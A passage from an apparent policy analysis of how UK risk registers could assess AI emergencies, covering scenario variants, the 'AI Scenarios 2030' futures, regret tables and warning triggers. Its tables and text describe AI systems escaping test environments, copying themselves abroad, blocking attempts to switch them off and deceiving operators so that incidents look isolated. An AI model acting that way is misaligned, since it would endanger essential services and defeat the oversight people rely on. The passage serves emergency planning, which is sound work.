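The government was therefore willing to publish an entry with a very wide range, so it can't easily argue that AI's likelihood is too uncertain for the register. It has not made that argument publicly; its stated reason for leaving AI off is that AI is a chronic risk.

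On the overview grid, the outage shares a box with severe space weather, low temperatures and outbreaks of emerging diseases. In 2025 the government gave severe space weather a 5–25% chance over five years, according to the National Audit Office. Officials have long weather records to work from, but the outage scenario is based on a single event in July 2024, and the grid does not show this difference.

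Officials could draw similar lines for an AI emergency. With the three invented experts, the line would run from 1 to 5, the full width of the grid. That would be less misleading than a single dot at 4, but the line would look the same if every expert agreed that the chance could be anything from 0.1% to 30%. Officials would have to explain in the text beside the chart that the experts fall into separate camps and that they disagree about how fast AI will improve.

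Publishing a central dot could still do harm. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, warned that advice based on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions when uncertainty is deep. If officials gave AI a 4 in one edition and a 1 or a 5 in the next, many readers would assume the first score had been a mistake, even if officials had sensibly revised it after learning which expert was right. The line from 1 to 5 would avoid that problem, but it would rule out nothing, so it would not help a planner with a limited budget choose between AI and floods.

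## What can be used beside or instead of a single score?

Planners can prepare for an AI emergency without agreeing on how likely it is. They already do this for other dangers, and in June 2026 the UK government published a set of AI futures without probabilities. The alternatives to a single score take more work, and each misses some AI dangers.

### Several scenarios for each risk

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, published in July 2024, examined how well the country had prepared for a pandemic. NHS Providers' *UK Covid-19 Public Inquiry Module 1 report* (2024), a briefing from the body that represents NHS trusts, lists five faults that the Inquiry found in the country's risk assessment. The government relied too much on a single scenario, pandemic influenza, and planned to deal with the effects of the disease instead of stopping its spread. It paid too little attention to long-term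 risks and to how one emergency can set off others, and it did not connect its risk assessments closely enough with its plans.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended a new approach that "moves away from a reliance on single reasonable worst-case scenarios". A single worst case can mislead ministers both before and during an emergency. Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry's first report calls for fundamental reform to civil emergency planning* reports that Mark Sedwill, the UK's most senior civil servant when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that the government was slow to act because it focused too much on whether the worst case would happen and too little on what would probably happen.

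The UK Government (2025) agreed in its January reply that officials should not base risk assessment on one worst case alone. It said its guidance already required departments to consider several scenarios when assessing a risk's impact, and it promised to make the variations more prominent in the NSRA. But it kept the reasonable worst case as the benchmark for building general capabilities, such as teams and stockpiles that can be used in many kinds of emergency.

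The public register had changed little by July 2026, when the Cabinet Office still described it as setting out one worst case for each risk. The Cabinet Office said a review of the NSRA's method was considering multiple scenarios and that any changes would come from 2027, at least two and a half years after the Inquiry's recommendation. The Inquiry had meanwhile repeated its advice. The first lesson in its second report, as reposted in East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), is that planners must anticipate multiple scenarios before and during an emergency.

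The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA), which deals with infectious diseases and other health threats, has gone a little further. Its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2025) looks five years ahead and adapts the NSRA's techniques. UKHSA still writes a worst case for each hazard, but it chose its examples to show the different ways hazards can reach people, and one of the assessment's seven themes is events that happen together. The UK Government says the agency also uses several planning assumptions, including some for scenarios in which a response has already reduced the harm.

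Loss of control would suit this treatment, because its variants need different responses. The three in the table are invented.

| Variant | What happens | What responders would need |
|---|---|---|
| Short escape | Agents leave a test environment and break into one company. Their developer stops them within days. | quick reporting by the developer, and specialists who can look for remaining copies |
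| Wide disruption | Copies run on rented computers in several countries and disable a supplier that many hospitals use. Regaining control takes three weeks. | contacts abroad, legal powers over hosting companies, and a way to run hospitals without the supplier |
| Entrenched system | An AI system that helps to run power and water networks blocks attempts to switch it off. Removing it would cut off supplies. | staff who can run the networks by hand, and a minister with the authority to accept the cuts |

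A country that prepared only for the entrenched system would have nobody ready to track down copies on foreign computers. Boats bought for the largest flood also work in a smaller one, but preparing for the worst AI case doesn't cover the milder ones. Separating the variants would also narrow the disagreement about likelihood. Experts who can't agree on the chance of an entrenched system might well agree that a short escape is likely, since something similar happened in the summer of 2026. Officials could then score that variant and leave the others without a likelihood.

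The main drawback of using several scenarios is the extra work. Three variants for each of the register's 95 risks would make 285 scenarios for owners to write, experts to challenge and local planners to read. The government could limit the work by writing extra variants only where the plans would differ, as it already does for flooding. Several scenarios can also share one mistaken assumption. If all of them assumed that the developer notices the escape and reports it, planners would be as exposed as they were when they planned only for influenza.

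### Five futures without probabilities

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five versions of the world in which an emergency might happen, whereas the variants of a single risk describe different emergencies in a country much like today's. It came out on 15 June, a month before the latest register. The AI Security Institute and the science department helped produce it, and its workshops included 13 departments and agencies, among them the Cabinet Office, which runs the register.

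The method dates from 2023, when the office worked with more than 70 experts on an earlier set of scenarios. They picked five important and highly uncertain factors, such as how fast AI would improve and how far countries would cooperate. For each factor they described two plausible extremes for 2030, which gave 32 possible combinations. They removed the combinations that made no sense, and the experts voted for the five most varied and informative of the remaining 13.

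For the 2026 edition, the office added job losses as a sixth factor, rewrote the evidence and all the scenarios, and placed each scenario on a 1-to-5 scale for each factor. The table shows three of the six scales.

| Scenario | AI progress | Capability | Security | Job losses | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | slows | 1 | 4 | 1 | People use AI widely but give it little autonomy, and defences mostly keep pace with attackers. |
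| Open Frontier | slows | 1 | 2 | 3 | Models that anyone can download come close to the best closed ones, and attackers outpace defenders. |
| Augmented Growth | continues | 3 | 5 | 2 | The economy booms and allied countries share safety standards. |
| Transformation Economy | continues | 3 | 4 | 4 | Two American companies dominate, and UK unemployment reaches recession levels. |
| Take-Off | speeds up | 5 | 1 | 5 | The leading system hides goals of its own and controls critical services. |

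These numbers describe conditions, not likelihood. A 5 for security means that AI systems mostly do what their operators intend, and even a 1 for capability means that they are substantially better than those of 2026.

The Government Office for Science considered estimating the likelihood of its five scenarios "outside the scope" of its work. It argued that more data or probability calculations can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. The scenarios also overlap, and one could turn into another, so officials couldn't give them percentages that add up to 100. The office assumed no UK government action in any scenario, so that departments can test their own policies against all of them.

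The office still made some judgements of likelihood. In its key findings, it expects a few companies to still dominate the most advanced AI in 2030, but in Open Frontier many companies and countries compete at that level. A reader could reasonably conclude that the office thinks Open Frontier is less likely than the other futures.

Loss of control does serious damage in two of the scenarios, Take-Off and Open Frontier. In Open Frontier, AI progress has slowed, but operators still occasionally lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources, coordinate large numbers of copies and evade shutdown. If that is plausible, an official can't dismiss the danger just by predicting a slowdown, because the danger also depends on who can run the models and how good the defences are.

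Policymakers are meant to use the scenarios in three ways. In backcasting, they choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In stress testing, they check an existing policy against all five scenarios, note where it fails and look for actions that help in more than one. They can also imagine a shock, such as a safety check that fails because nobody can test a general-purpose system in every use.

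The health department tested its policies against three futures, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, then interviewed clinicians, regulators and AI companies about the results. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, because it mainly wanted to know how the health and care system would use and govern such AI. The choice of futures made sense for that question, but dropping the two slow ones has much the same effect as giving them a probability of zero. It also removed Open Frontier, in which frequent cyber attacks and runaway systems would matter a great deal to hospitals.

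A department needs workshops, interviews and several months to use the scenarios well. A fire service would get little from them directly, because they contain no casualty figures and no particular emergency to rehearse. Departments can also ignore them, whereas the owner of a risk in the register has to assess that risk.

### Choosing measures that hold up

Officials who have several futures and no probabilities still have to decide what to pay for. The usual approach is to estimate how likely each future is and pick the measure with the best average result. In robust decision making, a method that Robert Lempert and other researchers developed at RAND, analysts leave the probabilities until last:

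1. They list the available measures and agree on what would count as success.
2. They work out how each measure would perform in many different futures.
3. They look for the conditions in which a promising measure fails badly.
4. They change the measure, or combine it with another, and test it again.
5. They ask decision makers whether the remaining failures are likely enough to worry about.

Analysts usually run the second step on a computer model, with hundreds or thousands of possible futures. American water managers have used the method to plan for shortages on the Colorado River without being sure how much water it would carry.

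As a much smaller example of how it could work for AI, suppose a government is considering two measures against runaway AI systems. It could make agreements with AI companies to shut down their models in an emergency, or pay hospitals and water companies to keep manual backups. The table shows invented total costs, covering both spending and damage, in billions of pounds. "Largest regret" is the most a choice could cost above the lowest-cost choice for the same future.

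| Choice | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Take-Off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 1 | 12 | 40 | 31 |
| Shutdown agreements | 2 | 11 | 15 | 6 |
| Manual backups | 3 | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Both measures | 4 | 6 | 9 | 3 |

An official who planned only for Slow Burn, thinking it the most likely future, would take no new measures. The shutdown agreements help greatly in Take-Off but hardly at all in Open Frontier, where anyone can run a powerful model. The backups work well in Open Frontier but leave large costs in Take-Off. A government that paid for both would never be more than £3 billion worse off than if it had made the best choice for the future that occurred.

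The method also makes the likelihood question easier. If the only possible futures were Slow Burn and Take-Off, doing both would be cheapest on average if the chance of Take-Off were above 25%. Between about 4% and 25%, the shutdown agreements alone would be cheapest. Two experts who put the chance at 30% and 60% would therefore recommend the same measures.

The weakness of a regret table is that the losses in it may be as uncertain as the probabilities. Engineers can model a river, but nobody has a tested model of the damage that a runaway AI system would do. The result also depends on which futures the analysts include. If they added one in which AI killed everyone unless the government stopped all development, the regret in that future would outweigh everything else in the table. The analysts would have to decide whether that future was plausible enough to include, which again requires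 a rough judgement of likelihood.

Departments can do a simpler version without a model by marking whether each policy works, partly works or fails in each of the five AI scenarios. This is close to the stress testing that the Government Office for Science recommends. Marking policies this way would expose a plan that works only if a few companies control the best models, though it can't show how much to spend on fixing the plan.

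### Planning for what breaks

Manual backups are useful in many scenarios because a hospital needs water whatever has cut off the supply. The UK government described the 2025 register as a "cause-agnostic basis for planning" for the consequences that risks share. Without estimating the probability of any cause, a planner can apply the same reasoning to weak points by listing what a service depends on, asking how long it could run without each item, and arranging substitutes for those whose loss would stop it soonest.

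British officials already measure some aspects of preparedness. In 2026 the Cabinet Office assessed the government's readiness in 23 response capabilities and, for the first time, had a dedicated team challenge the results. A parallel assessment of local resilience forums has covered areas including evacuation, telecoms, water supply, cyber attacks and excess deaths. Officials also planned to pilot an index of how well critical infrastructure operators could withstand cyber attacks.

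The approach covers AI-assisted attacks on essential services well. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against an AI-assisted attack, a ransomware gang and a faulty update. The approach also covers the failure of a widely used AI system, provided the backup doesn't depend on the same system. It partly covers biological attacks, because mass illness requires beds, staff and protective equipment whoever designed the pathogen, but vaccines and drugs are harder to prepare without knowing what the pathogen might be.

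Backup planning is much weaker against loss of control over AI than against storms, because a system trying to avoid shutdown might disable the backup generator or attack several services at once. The UK government advises organisations to check how their plans would work if power and water failed together, which would help. But backups would only limit the damage while somebody else tried to stop the system.

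Backups do little against slow harms such as job losses and declining trust, which don't interrupt any one service. Growing dependence on AI could also weaken the backups. In Augmented Growth, one of the more hopeful scenarios, many workers rely entirely on AI to do their jobs and struggle when it fails. A hospital's plan to work by hand would then be useless unless staff practised it.

Planning for consequences can also draw attention away from prevention, a mistake the Inquiry criticised the government for making before Covid-19. The mistake could be worse for loss of control, because stopping a system before it spreads may be far easier than coping afterwards, and may be the only thing that works.

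A related option is to score readiness. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggested a grid that replaces likelihood with preparedness, and in January 2025 the UK Government promised to pilot the idea by 2026. It would suit AI, because experts who disagree widely about the chance of an emergency can still agree on whether ministers have the legal power to shut down a model, or whether anyone has rehearsed doing it. Officials might have to keep the scores secret, since attackers could learn from a low one where to strike.

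The Cabinet Office did not mention the pilot in its July 2026 account of how it assesses the country's resilience. The 23 capabilities are the nearest existing measure, but officials assess them against planning assumptions based on reasonable worst cases, so a danger without its own worst case can't show up as a gap.

### Updating faster

Any assessment of AI goes out of date quickly, whether or not it includes probabilities. Departments now update the NSRA several times a year, according to the UK Government, but the last three editions of the public register came out about a year and a half apart, in August 2023, January 2025 and July 2026.

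An 18-month gap between editions is short enough for earthquakes and probably for floods, but too long for AI. Eight days after the 2026 register came out, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. If the next edition takes another 18 months, local planners will be using the old one until January 2028. The government's AI scenarios had a similar delay. The first set was written in 2023 but not published until April 2025, and officials replaced it 14 months later because AI had changed so much.

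More frequent editions would create more work for local resilience forums, which base their registers on the national one. The government could instead publish changes to single entries as it makes them. That would help with the entries on cyber attacks but not with the entry on AI itself, which is in the Chronic Risks Analysis and not covered by the NSRA's rolling updates.

Officials could also agree in advance on the events that would make them reassess a risk. The UK Government's plans for individual catastrophic risks include "trigger points" for when an emergency might become catastrophic, and rules on who then takes decisions. For AI, a trigger could come much earlier and prompt a new assessment instead of an emergency response. Somebody would have to choose a measurable indicator, set a threshold, name the people who check it and say how soon the risk's owner must respond.

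The AI scenarios contain rough versions of such thresholds. The Government Office for Science expects that if progress slows, AI systems in 2030 will complete tasks that take an experienced person days, in fields such as software and cyber security. If progress continues, they could complete tasks that would take that person a month or longer. In the Take-Off scenario, systems can pursue goals over any length of time. A system that completed month-long tasks in 2028 would therefore be strong evidence against the two slow scenarios.

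Triggers have to allow for the time it takes to prepare. Suppose officials are worried about AI systems that can carry out alone a cyber attack that would take a person a month, or about 160 working hours, and ministers would need 18 months to get new powers through Parliament. At the AI Security Institute's five-month doubling time, the length of task that AI can complete would grow about twelvefold in that time, so officials would have to start when systems could manage tasks of about 13 hours. If the length doubled every seven months, a rate that the Government Office for Science cites across many kinds of task, they could wait until systems could manage about 27 hours.

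METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had already measured 12 hours for software tasks in February 2026, according to the same office. This suggests that officials who wanted an 18-month warning would have had to choose their threshold before the 2026 register came out. It does not show that the threshold had been reached, because METR's figure is for software tasks rather than cyber attacks, and for tasks that models complete about half the time.

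The main objection to triggers is that they depend on tests, and the Government Office for Science expects AI systems to become harder to evaluate as they improve. In the Take-Off scenario, the leading system deceives its operators so well that incidents look isolated and fixes seem to work. Warning signs would therefore be least reliable in the most dangerous future. A partial answer is to add a trigger that requires a risk's owner to reassess the risk when evaluators report that they can no longer tell what a system can do.

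Triggers also need staff, cooperation from AI companies and some tolerance for false alarms. An official who reassesses a risk and finds no change loses a few days' work, which seems acceptable. Emergency measures that disrupt businesses would need stronger evidence than a reassessment does.

### The case for keeping scores

None of these methods lets a finance minister compare AI with flooding. In the robust decision making example, the case for paying for both measures depended on whether Take-Off had more than a 25% chance, which somebody still had to judge. A treasury that can pay for flood defences or AI backups, but not both, needs at least a rough idea of how often each would be useful.

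People can also check scores against what happens. After Covid-19, they could see how wrong officials' 2017 estimate for new infectious diseases had been. Nobody could show in the same way that the five AI scenarios were wrong, because their publishers say they are not predictions and that the real future will mix elements of several.

In the UK, a high score also affects how the government prepares for a risk. The UK Government gives the Cabinet Office a larger role in risks with a catastrophic impact score in the NSRA, and is writing plans with trigger points for them. The Cabinet Office also intends to have independent panels scrutinise preparations for the crises with the highest impact. The government's crisis data centre has a digital version of the NSRA that can show ministers which consequences would get worse if two risks struck together. Unless the classified NSRA includes loss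 of control, officials can't look it up in the digital version, and the panels are unlikely to consider it.

These benefits come from the impact score and from being on the list, so they don't require a likelihood score. The register could probably include an entry without a full score. In 2025 the UK government removed the risk grid from its entry on malicious drones and kept the rest.

Officials who wanted to keep a likelihood score for an AI emergency could publish three instead of one, for the slower, continued and faster progress trajectories that the Government Office for Science has already defined. The Forecasting Research Institute's separate estimates for slow and rapid progress are an example of this approach. Experts would still disagree about each score, and three scores are harder to read than one. But if progress sped up, planners would already know which score to use.
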